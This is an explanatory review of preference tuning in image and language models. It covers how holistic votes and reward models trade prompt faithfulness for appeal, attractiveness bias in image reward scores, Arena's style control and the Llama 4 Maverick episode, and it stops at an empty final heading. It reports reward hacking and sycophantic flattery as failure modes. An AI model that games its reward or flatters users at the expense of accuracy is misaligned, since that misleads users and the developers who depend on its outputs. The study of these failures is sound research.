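# Instruction Faithfulness and Pleasingness in Preference-Tuned Image and Language Models

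## Preference tuning, faithfulness and pleasingness

Preference tuning trains an image or language model towards the outputs that people choose when they compare two at a time. It is a standard stage in building chat assistants, and developers of image models also use it. People who compare outputs care whether each one follows the prompt, but they also respond to how attractive it is, and the more attractive output may follow the prompt less closely.

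*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) includes an example of the gap between looking good and doing what was asked. The prompt requests a picture in the storybook style of Elsa Beskow, the Swedish children's author and illustrator. FLUX.2-dev, an openly released image model, keeps to that style, but after further training it returns something close to a film still. A viewer who had not read the prompt might well prefer the second picture. The further training drew on people's choices but also rewarded images for containing what the prompt requested, so the example does not show how much of the gap comes from those choices.

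### From votes to a tuned generator

The process starts with a generator, a model that produces an image or text from a prompt. One generator answers the same prompt twice, or two generators answer it once each, and a person picks the better output. Usually the person gives a single overall verdict, called a holistic vote, and isn't asked to judge separately how well the output follows the prompt and how good it looks. Arena, a public site formerly known as LMArena and Chatbot Arena, gathers such votes from users who compare anonymous models on their own prompts. Ban and colleagues, who all work for the company behind the site, filtered out careless voters and poor prompts, then used about five million votes on images from more than 100 generators, cast between April 2025 and June 2026.

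People cannot judge every output that a generator makes during training, so developers fit a reward model to the votes. It takes in a prompt and an output and returns one number. The usual construction is a language model (for pictures, one that also accepts images) with a small extra layer that turns its internal state at the end of the input into a score. The link between scores and votes is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

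P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two outputs for the same prompt. Equal scores predict an even split of the votes. A lead of one point predicts that A gets 73% of them, and a lead of two points predicts 88%. Only the difference between the scores matters. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the predictions, so a score of 3.5 means nothing on its own. Training the reward model minimises −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over the recorded votes. This loss is small when the chosen output scores well above the rejected one, and large when it scores well below.

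Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, classify Bradley–Terry as a random utility model, in which an option is more likely to be chosen the more its utility exceeds that of the alternative. On that reading, the score estimates how much voters like an output overall.

The tuning itself comes last. In the standard formulation, developers look for the generator π that maximises

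E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x))

where x is a prompt, y is an output that π produces for it, and π_ref is the base model, the generator as it stood before preference tuning. The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty: the KL divergence measures how far the tuned generator's spread of outputs has moved from the base model's, and it is zero when the two are identical. Developers include the penalty because a reward model is reliable only for outputs of roughly the kind that people voted on, and an unrestrained search for high scores soon leaves that territory.

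The constant β sets the price of moving away. For this objective the ideal solution has a simple form:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)

The tuned generator multiplies each of the base model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward. With β = 1, a one-point lead in reward makes an output about 2.7 times as likely, relative to its rival, as it was under the base model. With β = 0.2, the factor is about 148. These figures follow Lambert's convention, in which β is the weight on the penalty. Shapira and colleagues weight the penalty by 1/β, so in their formulas a larger β pushes the generator harder towards reward.

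According to Lambert, OpenAI first trained InstructGPT, the language model that set the pattern for preference tuning, on roughly 10,000 examples of instructions with good answers. It then fitted a reward model using 33,000 prompts and tuned the language model against that reward model on 31,000 prompts.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the generator directly on pairs of outputs that people have voted on, without a separate reward model. It widens the gap in probability between the chosen and rejected outputs relative to the base model. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples many outputs for one prompt, scores them, and shifts probability towards those that score above the group's average. Best-of-N sampling draws N outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the generator.

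These methods were first developed for language models, which write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and assign a probability to each, so anyone with the model can compute the probability of a whole answer by multiplying them. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it over many steps, and the probability of the finished image depends on every path of intermediate noise that could have led to it. This makes applying DPO directly intractable, as *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) explains. Diffusion-DPO, a 2024 adaptation, instead compares how accurately the tuned model and the base model remove noise from the chosen and the rejected image, as *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (2026) describes.

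GRPO relies on randomness during sampling, but flow-matching models, the related family that includes FLUX.2, follow a fixed path from a given starting noise to an image. *Flow-GRPO* (2025) therefore adds randomness to the sampling steps while preserving the overall distribution of images.

The signal comes from the same source throughout. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the same sequence for image generators as for language models: supervised training, a reward model, then tuning. It also warns that the tuning can exploit flaws in the reward model.

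### What following a prompt involves

Faithfulness is the degree to which an output contains what the prompt asked for and leaves out what it excluded. An output can do one without the other. For example, one Arena user asked for a round, ultra-modern logo for a YouTube channel named MaurzTV, with a space and science theme and no background. A logo without the name would omit something the user requested, while a good logo in front of a glowing nebula would suit the theme but include a background the user had ruled out.

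Another prompt in Ban and colleagues' work asks for children's toys that appear only as ghostly shapes in the steam from a forgotten cup of tea. One tuned model added a solid wooden horse on the table. This violates the prompt, but a viewer checking only for toys would accept the image.

An image can also follow a prompt's wording but miss its intent. A user who asks for a minimalist image hasn't explicitly forbidden a vase of flowers, a patterned rug or a cat, but an image with all three defeats the purpose. Ban and colleagues count such additions as violations because the user's aim implies that they should be left out.

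A prompt's literal wording sometimes specifies more than the user is likely to need. For example, one prompt for a colouring-book page specifies 8.5 by 11 inches, 300 dots per inch and a half-inch margin. The team generated 21 yes/no questions to check images against this prompt, most of them about the drawing itself. On page format, they asked only whether the page is upright and has a visible margin. That is a sensible interpretation, but it involves guessing what the user needs, as any measure of faithfulness that goes beyond literal wording does to some extent.

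### Pleasingness and the open prompt

Pleasingness, or appeal, is the degree to which an output attracts or flatters the person judging it, regardless of what the prompt asked. It may come from dramatic light, fine detail or a handsome face in a picture, or from warmth, a confident tone or tidy formatting in a text. Lambert gives two example replies to a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. One bluntly tells the user to practise, sleep and stop overthinking. The other acknowledges that the situation sounds stressful, then recommends a practice run and some rest. The replies give much the same practical advice and differ mostly in how it feels to receive it.

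People want good-looking pictures and civil answers, and when a prompt asks for something beautiful, beauty is part of faithfulness. Appeal becomes a problem when it replaces something the user needed. In sycophancy, for example, a model endorses or flatters the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement.

The more a prompt specifies, the more faithfulness and pleasingness can conflict. "Cat in red moccasins", another prompt from Ban and colleagues' collection, requires only a cat wearing red moccasins. It leaves the setting, medium, lighting and the cat's expression open, so a generator can choose the most attractive option for each without violating the prompt. "Top down pixel trader space ship with no background" specifies the viewpoint, medium, subject and surroundings, so a field of stars behind the ship would be an error, however attractive. Text prompts can be open too. Lambert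 asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish, and because both complied, choosing between the poems is mostly a matter of taste.

Open prompts are common. Ban and colleagues used a language model to sort 10,000 training prompts by how much room they leave for unrequested additions. It labelled 3,140 strict, 4,443 neutral and 2,405 open, and failed to label the other 12. Open prompts probably make up a larger share of everything users type, because the team had already removed requests it considered too short or not detailed enough.

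The labels are judgements about intent. Two of the researchers labelled 400 other prompts by hand, and their labels matched the classifier's on 77.8% of them. The most common disagreement was over 36 prompts that the researchers labelled neutral and the classifier labelled open. The match rose to 89.5% when the only distinction was whether a prompt was strict.

If two pictures both show a cat in red moccasins, a vote for the prettier one therefore doesn't show whether the voter cares about faithfulness. Such votes can still change what a generator tends to produce. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) reports an image model that, late in its tuning, drifted towards anime or illustration when the prompt did not call for realism, and occasionally added unrequested people to scenes. The drift in the Beskow case was towards photographs, so rewards can change a model's style in either direction.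 An anime cat is a legitimate response to a prompt that leaves the style open, but the tendency becomes a fault when it carries over to a prompt that names another style.

### One score for two qualities

When raters cast one vote that reflects both appeal and faithfulness, an image can win most of the votes despite meeting fewer of the prompt's requirements. Suppose a prompt makes four requirements. Image A has an appeal of 2 and meets three of them, and image B has an appeal of 1 and meets all four. Suppose also that a rater's utility, the overall liking on which the vote is based, equals appeal plus twice the share of requirements met. Image A then scores 2 + 2 × 0.75 = 3.5, and image B scores 1 + 2 × 1 = 3. If the logistic function σ converts the difference in scores into the probability of choosing A, then A wins about 62% of the votes, since σ(0.5) ≈ 0.62.

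This rater does value following the prompt, since full compliance adds two points, as much as image A's entire appeal. But missing one requirement lowers the score by only half a point, while A's extra appeal adds a full point. The weight on the share of requirements met would have to rise from 2 to 4 for the votes to split evenly, and to 6 for B to win by A's current margin.

Now take a second pair for the same prompt. Images C and D are equally attractive, and C meets one requirement more.

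| Pair | Winner | Loser | Lead | Winner's share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A: appeal 2, meets 3 of 4, utility 3.5 | B: appeal 1, meets 4 of 4, utility 3 | 0.5 | 62% |
| C and D | C: appeal 1, meets 4 of 4, utility 3 | D: appeal 1, meets 3 of 4, utility 2.5 | 0.5 | 62% |

The prettier image won the first pair and the more faithful one won the second, but the votes and the gap in score were identical, so the learned score no longer shows why A won. With enough varied pairs, a reward model could in principle learn the rater's whole formula, since it receives both the prompt and the image. But it would still output only the sum, which is what the tuning optimizes. Half a point of extra appeal raises that sum as much as meeting one more requirement, so tuning will tend to increase whichever is easier to produce. Ban and colleagues offer this explanation for the loss of faithfulness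 they saw when they trained on a single preference reward.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that a single score can rank outputs perfectly for a particular task, but that it becomes dangerous when it omits or misvalues information and an optimiser can exploit the error. Preference votes can introduce both faults. Raters may sacrifice more of the requirements for better looks than the developer would accept. A requirement may also appear so rarely in the votes that it barely affects the reward model, which Ban and colleagues consider a weakness of preference rewards when a prompt lists many objects.

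Reward hacking means raising a reward score without improving what the reward was meant to measure. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines it somewhat more narrowly, as optimisation that systematically shifts probability towards outputs that maximise r̃, the proxy used in training, while degrading r*, the true objective. Lambert distinguishes this kind of failure from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. A generator that over-optimises its reward earns higher scores on new prompts as well, but the score is the wrong target.

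Rewards for following the prompt have the same weakness. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that these rewards led to hacking, as did rewards for aesthetics and human preference. A common result across the reward models it covered was images full of visible artefacts that still scored well.

Image A's half-point lead over image B is correct if the developer wanted the reward to predict votes. But if the developer wanted it to measure how well an image matches the user's description, the lead is an error, and tuning will result in reward hacking by making images like A more common.

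## What people reward when they compare two outputs

How much a vote reflects faithfulness to the prompt depends partly on the voter's instructions. Raters for the main image preference datasets received quite different instructions, and some were explicitly told to put image quality ahead of faithfulness.

### What raters are told

Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, built a web app where people typed their own prompts, saw two images at a time and picked one or declared a tie. The instruction was to click on the image they personally preferred, with no mention of the prompt. But these raters had written the prompts, so they knew what they wanted better than a hired rater would. The training set contains 583,747 comparisons from 4,375 users.

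The team trained a reward model, PickScore, on these choices. It predicted users' choices on new prompts with 70.5% accuracy, against 68.0% for people who had not written the prompts and 56.8% for random guessing. Compared with CLIP-H, a general-purpose model that measures how well an image matches a text, PickScore often favoured the better-looking image, sometimes even when it followed the prompt less faithfully. But users did not choose on looks alone. An aesthetics predictor, which scores an image without the prompt, did no better than random guessing, while CLIP-H reached 60.8%.

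Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) hired 57 contractors to rank images for the second version of the Human Preference Dataset (HPD v2), described in *Human Preference Score v2*, and gave them written rules. Raters were to consider both how well an image matched the prompt and its quality, but to rank the more appealing and better-made image first even when the other matched the prompt better. Prompt match decided the ranking only when the images were about equally attractive. In one worked example, the prompt is for a cat with two horns, and a picture with elf ears instead of horns ranks above a blurred one with severe structural faults.

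Wu and colleagues also had ChatGPT remove most style words from the prompts before they generated the images. For example, a request for a Renaissance oil painting of the goddess Isis in the style of two named artists became a request for a regal depiction of her. This meant raters saw far fewer self-contradictory prompts. It probably also left fewer pairs in which only one image followed a requested style.

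The next version, HPDv3, does not rank its criteria in this way. In *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) asked raters to choose on aesthetics, similarity to the prompt and overall coherence, and set no fixed standard. Nine to 19 people judged each pair, and the team trained its reward model only on pairs where confidence in the raters' agreement exceeded 95%. This filter removes noise, but it may also remove the pairs most useful for studying the trade-off between aesthetics and faithfulness. If raters split 62 to 38 between a prettier image and a more faithful one, for example, that pair would probably be excluded.

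Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, gave their raters three criteria: alignment with the text, fidelity and harmlessness. "Fidelity" means being true to the thing depicted rather than to the prompt, so Spider-Man should have two legs, for instance, and a unicorn one horn. Raters were to put fidelity and harmlessness above alignment in most cases, but to prefer an image that clearly matched the text better if it fell only slightly short on the other two. They also had to score every image from 1 to 7 for alignment, fidelity and overall quality before ranking it, and could not submit a ranking that contradicted their scores. Beauty is not one of the three criteria, although the description of a top fidelity score mentions beautiful pictures.

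If a reward model trained on HPD v2 values an image's looks over its match to the prompt, it is therefore partly reproducing a rule that the dataset's developers wrote. The votes don't show how often the contractors would have made the same choice without that rule.

### Attractive faces and judgements of quality

Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, tested the effect of wording directly. They recruited 51 people online and kept the answers of 47. Each participant ranked 20 sets of four faces, by either "image fidelity/quality" or "aesthetic preference". The researchers told participants that AI had generated all the faces, but half were real photographs from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits. Participants then rated the faces from 0 to 100 for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity.

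The main analysis used only the two photographs in each set. Since both were real, the researchers assumed they were about equally realistic, so realism would not explain a consistent preference for the more attractive face. For each participant, they averaged how much more attractive the higher-ranked photograph was than the lower-ranked one. These averages tended to be above zero under both the quality wording (p = 0.0018) and the aesthetic wording (p = 0.0006), and the gap was larger under the aesthetic wording (p = 0.028). Participants also tended to rank trustworthy-looking faces higher, though the evidence for this was weaker. Familiarity had no significant effect.

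The p-values are evidence that an effect exists, but they don't measure its size. The direction of causation is also uncertain, because the same people ranked the faces and then rated them. As Mannering and colleagues acknowledge, participants may have rated a face as more attractive because they had just put it at the top. Ratings from a separate group would remove this problem. Photographs can also differ in quality, and flattering light improves both the portrait and the look of the person in it. The team checked quality only roughly, by confirming that none of the photographs carried the collection's "blurry" label.

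The researchers replayed the votes as contests between a team of real faces and a team of generated faces to see how such votes could affect a leaderboard. They used Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the difference between two ratings predicts how often each side wins. From each set of four faces, they picked the less attractive photograph and the more attractive generated face, according to the participants' ratings. Over 10,000 simulated runs, the generated team finished about 124 points ahead on average, which corresponds to winning 67% of contests on the usual Elo scale.

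When the selection was reversed so that the photographs were the more attractive group, they led by only 12 points, winning 52% of contests. A smaller lead was to be expected, because the attractiveness gap was about 34 points on a 100-point scale in the first match-up and 10 in the second. Two results are little to go on, but a straight line through them would put the generated faces about 19 points ahead at equal attractiveness, so there is no sign that raters favoured real photographs as such. Under the quality wording, the generated faces kept a 3-point lead over the more attractive photographs.

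The simulation has the same weakness as the user study, because the same participants voted in the contests and supplied the ratings used to pick the teams. Mannering and colleagues present it as demonstrating a vulnerability, not as measuring any actual leaderboard. The faces came without a prompt to follow, so these results concern appeal and perceived quality, not faithfulness.

### From attractive faces to reward models and generators

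The same team then checked whether reward models had learned the pattern. They used an editing model to strengthen or weaken 40 attributes, such as blond hair, youth or attractiveness, one at a time in 100 CelebA-HQ portraits. The reward models scored the resulting 16,000 images with the caption "a photo of a face". The table gives the correlation between the strength of the attractiveness edit and the score.

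| Reward model | Training data | Correlation with attractiveness | Place among 40 attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | HPD v2 | 0.68 | 1st |
| PickScore | Pick-a-Pic | 0.64 | 1st |
| HPSv3 | HPDv3 | 0.52 | 1st |
| MPS | MHP, another set of ratings | 0.49 | 1st |
| ImageReward | ImageRewardDB | 0.30 | 4th |

Attractiveness was not among the five strongest correlates for CLIP or an aesthetics predictor, neither of which was trained on preference votes. Captions written by a language model tended to weaken the correlations, and for ImageReward they eliminated the correlation.

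Mannering and colleagues suggest that ImageReward does better because its raters' instructions put the least weight on personal taste. That fits their finding on wording. But ImageReward also differs from the others in its prompts, raters and base model, and a comparison of five reward models can't separate these causes.

An edit meant to make a face more attractive may change other things too, so the team repeated the test on unedited photographs. They used HPSv3, whose training data included high-quality real photographs. Its scores correlated with attractiveness at 0.35 in each of two collections, so attractiveness accounts for about 12% of the variation in scores, a noticeable but small share. Other people had supplied the attractiveness labels, which avoids the circularity of the user study.

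A reward model can score attractive faces higher without violating a prompt that asks only for a face, so the most relevant test of faithfulness used the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face". The researchers used ReNO, which leaves the generator unchanged and adjusts its random starting noise step by step to raise the reward. HPSv2.1 supplied the reward, and a separate model estimated attractiveness on a scale from 0 to 1.

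When prompted for an unattractive image, PixArt-α at first complied, with an average attractiveness of 0.15 over 5,000 images. After 20 steps of optimization against a reward model, the average had risen to 0.87 and the reward from 0.284 to 0.348. With SDXL-Turbo, attractiveness rose from 0.49 to 0.69. The reward model received the prompt throughout, yet its scores went up as the images moved away from what the prompt requested. In a smaller run of 50 steps, prompts for an attractive face, an unattractive face and simply a face all ended with highly attractive faces. Requests for other kinds of unattractive images have similar problems.

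ReNO changes only the starting noise, so this experiment reveals a fault in the reward but doesn't show what a generator trained on that reward would do. To test this, the team tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 on HPSv2.1 and a face generator on PickScore. Over three rounds of training, average attractiveness rose in both, and the faces became younger and more feminine. These runs did not include requests for unattractive faces, so they show a drift in what the generators produce by default. Given the ReNO result, it is reasonable to infer that tuning would also make the generators ignore such requests, but the team did not test this. The attractiveness estimates are also imperfect, as the model that produced them matched people's yes-or-no labels on 81% of held-out photographs.

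Mannering and colleagues tried to correct the reward after the fact. Their adjusted score is Ŝ = S + β₀A + β₁, where S is the original score and A is the estimated attractiveness of the face. They chose the constants β₀ and β₁ to minimise

‖S − Ŝ‖² + λ · I(A; Ŝ)

The first term keeps the new scores close to the old ones. The second, the mutual information, measures how much one can learn about the score from attractiveness alone, and λ sets the balance between them. They fitted the constants on 1,000 images from each of five generators and tested them on 9,000 more. Across four reward models, the original correlations ranged from 0.07 to 0.35, well below those for the edited portraits. After the correction, they ranged from −0.01 to 0.11.

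The correction suits prompts that don't mention attractiveness. When a prompt asks for an unattractive face, the score should fall as the face becomes more attractive, so a score independent of attractiveness is still wrong. The researchers tested the correction only on scores and did not tune a generator with it. Changing the instructions would affect the votes themselves, but in their study the quality wording reduced the effect without removing it.

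### Style control on Arena

Length, formatting and tone can make a text answer more appealing, much as a pretty face can in an image. *Does style matter?*, published in August 2024 by LMSYS, which then ran Arena, tried to separate the influence of these features from that of an answer's content. Its method, style control, extends the Bradley–Terry model that Arena already used to turn votes into rankings.

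In the ordinary version, each language model has a single strength β, which takes the place of the scores for individual outputs. Style control adds the differences in style between the two answers:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ · z)

Here z contains the differences between the two answers in their numbers of tokens, headers, bold passages and lists, and γ contains a weight for each. The calculation divides each difference by the sum of the two counts, so that it measures relative difference. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 0.02 on this measure, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33. The calculation then puts these values on a common scale and fits β and γ together to the recorded votes. If long answers win more often whichever model wrote them, the weight on length accounts for that advantage, and β estimates how the models would compare if their answers had the same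 style.

Length had by far the largest weight, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If two models were equally strong, an answer one unit longer than the other on the common scale would win about 56% of the votes. When LMSYS left length out, the weight on lists rose to 0.111, presumably because answers with lists also tend to be long.

An effect of that size was enough to reorder a close ranking:

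| Model | Original rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

On harder prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved into a tie for first place, while GPT-4o-mini fell from 4th to 11th.

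LMSYS cautions that the analysis is observational. The regression may count some real quality as style, for example when a longer answer is better because it includes a worked explanation. Style control also doesn't measure faithfulness to instructions. If a user asks for 50 words and one model writes 200, the adjustment discounts the usual advantage of length but adds no penalty for breaking the limit.

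In April 2025, Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, added the number of emojis and the tone of the answer. A language model sorted tone into five classes, from very negative to very positive. Length kept nearly the same weight, at 0.238. A very positive tone had a weight of 0.029 and a negative tone −0.043, while emojis had almost none. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, although that raw figure isn't adjusted for differences between the models that wrote them. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute this to prompts such as "Roast me", where the user asked for harshness.

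LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* found that the weights had since remained fairly stable in votes up to July 2025. By then, other sites were making similar adjustments. For example, the leaderboard in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) controls for length, formatting and loading time.

Arena has also used the same technique to adjust for influences other than style. In May 2026 it began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons partway through. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, these votes favoured the model on the left and models from the company that had produced the earlier replies in the chat. Arena added a term to the regression for each bias. Arena's public rankings dataset has versions with and without style control for text, vision, search and documents. It has only one version for image generation, so those rankings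 have no counterpart to the adjustment for length and formatting.

### The Llama 4 Maverick episode

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes Arena as the de facto standard for comparing generative models, with great influence on the press and the industry. That influence gave developers a reason to tune for Arena's voters. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it announced an Arena score of 1417 for Llama 4 Maverick. The announcement, which the programmer Willison reproduces in *llama 4*, attributes the score to an "experimental chat version".

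That version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Users soon noticed that the model they could download lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the one on the leaderboard, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. On 8 April Arena released more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. The model's answers in them were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and it announced changes to the rules for submissions. Arena then added the ordinary release, which ranked 32nd, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

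The drop from 2nd to 32nd is much larger than any in the table above, but the two versions may have differed in more than style. Chen and colleagues did find that controlling for style and tone lowered the experimental version's rank. Emojis probably didn't win the votes, since their weight in the regression was negligible, and may have been only the most visible part of a chattier style. We can't tell from the ranks alone whether the experimental version followed prompts less closely than the ordinary one.

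### Weaker effects in other text preferences

People don't always show a clear preference for longer or warmer answers. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) analysed HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset of about 169,000 pairs of chatbot answers. The chosen answer was on average only three words longer than the rejected one. Being chosen had a correlation of 0.017 with positive sentiment and −0.007 with markers of politeness, so neither was of practical use for predicting votes.

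The contrast with Arena may be partly due to the answers raters had to choose from. In most HH-RLHF pairs the two answers were of similar length, so raters had few chances to favour a much longer one. Arena compares models from different companies, whose answers vary more in length. The effect of length on Arena is also moderate, at 56% of votes for one unit of extra length, and it matters mainly because so many models are close in strength.

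A feature with little effect by itself can still help a reward model. Oprea and Bâra found that adding length as an explicit input raised their best model's accuracy on pairs from 72% to 75%. Adding toxicity, refusals and the response's similarity to the prompt raised it further, to 83%. They infer that such features work in combination, which simple correlations would miss.

The dataset also contains votes against flattery. In one conversation, a user says they feel much better when drunk. In the rejected reply, the assistant says it is glad the user is enjoying the alcohol, while the chosen reply suggests deep breathing or mindfulness as other ways to cope with stress.

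## How image reward models treat requests for unattractive pictures

The more closely an image follows a request for a blurred, gloomy or ugly picture, the less attractive most people will find it. A reward model that still puts the attractive image first has therefore ranked appeal above faithfulness. Mannering and colleagues used a prompt of this kind, for an unattractive face, but it covers only one kind of subject.

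Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader test in *Position*. They argue that requests for unattractive pictures are legitimate, and cite Dada artists, who used deliberate ugliness to confront the horror of the First World War. The test excludes accidental faults and unsafe content.

### How the test works

The researchers began with 300 captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with descriptions. They took 12 aesthetic dimensions, such as lighting, colour and detail, from VisionReward, a dataset in which people rated images on each dimension. Its rating guidelines describe what a bad image looks like on each one. For every caption, the researchers drew two to four dimensions at random and gave the "bad" descriptions to Qwen3-VL-235B, a language model that also accepts images. The model rewrote the caption as a request for a picture with those faults.

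Each generator then produced two images, a plain one (I_o) from the original caption (p_o) and an unattractive one (I_a) from the rewritten prompt (p_a). A reward model r scored both images against both prompts, which gives four numbers:

| Image | Scored against the caption | Scored against the rewritten prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | r(I_o, p_o) | r(I_o, p_a) |
| Unattractive | r(I_a, p_o) | r(I_a, p_a) |

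The scores against the caption measure how good each image is by ordinary standards, and so how far the generator departed from them. The scores against the rewritten prompt test the reward model. If the unattractive image fits that prompt better, r(I_a, p_a) should be higher than r(I_o, p_a).

Image generators don't always follow the prompt, so the team had Qwen3-VL-235B judge which image in each pair fit the prompt better, and dropped the ties. The model's ratings agreed with human ratings at a Cohen's kappa of 0.80, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The same model had written the prompts, so it might have interpreted them differently from people, but its agreement with the human ratings makes this less of a concern.

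### What the reward models chose

The table gives the share of pairs in which each model scored the better-fitting image higher.

| Model | Type | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP-L | image–text matching | 0.965 |
| CLIP-L | image–text matching | 0.913 |
| GPT-5-Chat | chatbot, as a baseline | 0.853 |
| PickScore | trained on preferences | 0.851 |
| HPS (first version) | trained on preferences | 0.835 |
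| ImageReward | trained on preferences | 0.762 |
| MPS | trained on preferences | 0.706 |
| HPSv2.1 | trained on preferences | 0.565 |
| HPSv3 | trained on preferences | 0.381 |

HPSv3 scored the wrong image higher in 62% of pairs, which is worse than chance. In one example, the rewritten prompt specified poor lighting and a noisy, low-quality picture, but HPSv3 gave 11.56 to the clean image and 0.17 to the one that matched the prompt.

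CLIP-L and BLIP-L serve as controls, since neither learned from preference votes. If the rewritten prompts were too complicated for models of this kind, CLIP-L and BLIP-L should have failed too. According to Guo and colleagues, they are also the base models for several of the reward models, so the gap is a rough measure of how much preference training lowered performance. ImageReward, which builds on BLIP, is 20 points below BLIP-L, and HPSv2.1, which builds on CLIP, is 35 points below CLIP-L. The team doesn't list HPSv3 among the models with a CLIP or BLIP base, so the controls show that the prompts were intelligible, but not how well HPSv3's own base model would have done.

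The result for HPSv2.1 fits its raters' instructions to rank the more appealing image first. HPSv3's raters had no such instruction, and Guo and colleagues attribute its result to the way raters and votes were selected. Raters had to reach 80% agreement with professional artists to take part, and training then excluded pairs on which they disagreed. Both steps would tend to filter out unusual tastes. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by training HPSv3 without the filters. Requests for ugly pictures may also have been too rare in the votes for the reward model to learn how to treat them.

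CLIP-L's accuracy and its F1 score of 0.954 together imply that the unattractive image was the right answer in about nine pairs out of ten. A model that always chose the unattractive image, without reading the prompt, would therefore have done about as well as CLIP-L. The test shows whether a reward model will rank an unattractive image first when the prompt calls for one, but it provides little evidence about whether the model can tell when the prompt doesn't.

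PickScore is the main counterexample to a general criticism of preference training. It was trained on holistic votes, yet it scored almost the same as GPT-5-Chat. That comparison somewhat favours PickScore, because the researchers counted GPT-5-Chat's ties as choices of the plain image, which was usually the wrong answer. But PickScore was also only six points behind CLIP-L. Its scores had one of the strongest correlations with facial attractiveness in Mannering and colleagues' study, so a reward model can favour attractive faces and still recognise most requests for a bad picture. PickScore may have benefited from having voters who wrote their own prompts, but it differs from the other models in too many ways to be sure.

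*Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* reports the opposite fault, in which reward models built on CLIP and BLIP give unduly low scores to richly detailed images of high aesthetic value. These scores are therefore not simple measures of beauty. But a model could underrate fine detail in ordinary pictures and still prefer a clean picture to a blurred one when the prompt asks for blur.

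### Gloomy faces, photographs and paintings

In a separate test of emotion alone, Guo and colleagues used Nano Banana, Google's closed-source image model, to generate happy faces and then edit them into sad, angry and fearful ones, changing as little else as possible. When the prompt described the negative emotion, HPSv3 scored the matching face higher than the happy one in 19% of cases for anger, 32% for fear and 44% for sadness. The corresponding figures were 96%, 79% and 95% for BLIP, and 55%, 49% and 77% for ImageReward.

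These figures may overstate the bias. Every negative face was made by editing an original happy face, so a reward model that penalises small editing flaws would score the happy faces higher even if expression did not affect its scores. Editing original sad faces into happy ones and repeating the comparison would show whether editing flaws contributed to the result.

The researchers also tested real photographs. They searched AVA, a dataset drawn from photography platforms, for pictures whose blur, grain or odd exposure looked deliberate, and kept 2,928. A language model wrote two captions for each photograph, one describing its content and style, and one describing only its content. The image generator Z-Image Turbo then made a clean picture from each content-only caption. HPSv3 scored each photograph and its clean version against the full caption.

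The clean pictures scored 5.90 points higher on average, on a scale of roughly 0 to 15. The gap reached 13.2 points for photographs that looked like degraded film and was around 8 for intentional blur and extreme exposure. The gap was much larger than the one between generated images. The team thinks this is because generated images keep some polish even when the prompt asks for ugliness. The gap remained large when the team repeated the comparison with generators that lack this polish.

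HPSv3 also gives low scores to art. About 10,000 paintings, with captions written by a language model, averaged 5.86. That average would rank tenth of 12 on the August 2025 HPSv3 leaderboard, below most modern generators. Edvard Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23, while attractive AI images typically score between 10 and 15. Henri Matisse's *Luxe, Calme et Volupté* scored 1.73, according to the team's conference slides, *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression* (2026). To check that a model could interpret such pictures, the researchers used BLIP to measure how well the paintings matched their captions. The match score averaged 0.996 and fell to 0.086 when they shuffled the captions.

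The paintings are weaker evidence than the photographs. Reward scores aren't strictly comparable across prompts, and the leaderboard images were made from different prompts than the paintings' captions. Munch was also not painting in response to a prompt. The photographs were compared with clean pictures under the same caption, and HPSv3 scored the image that left out the requested style clearly higher.

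### What the generators produced

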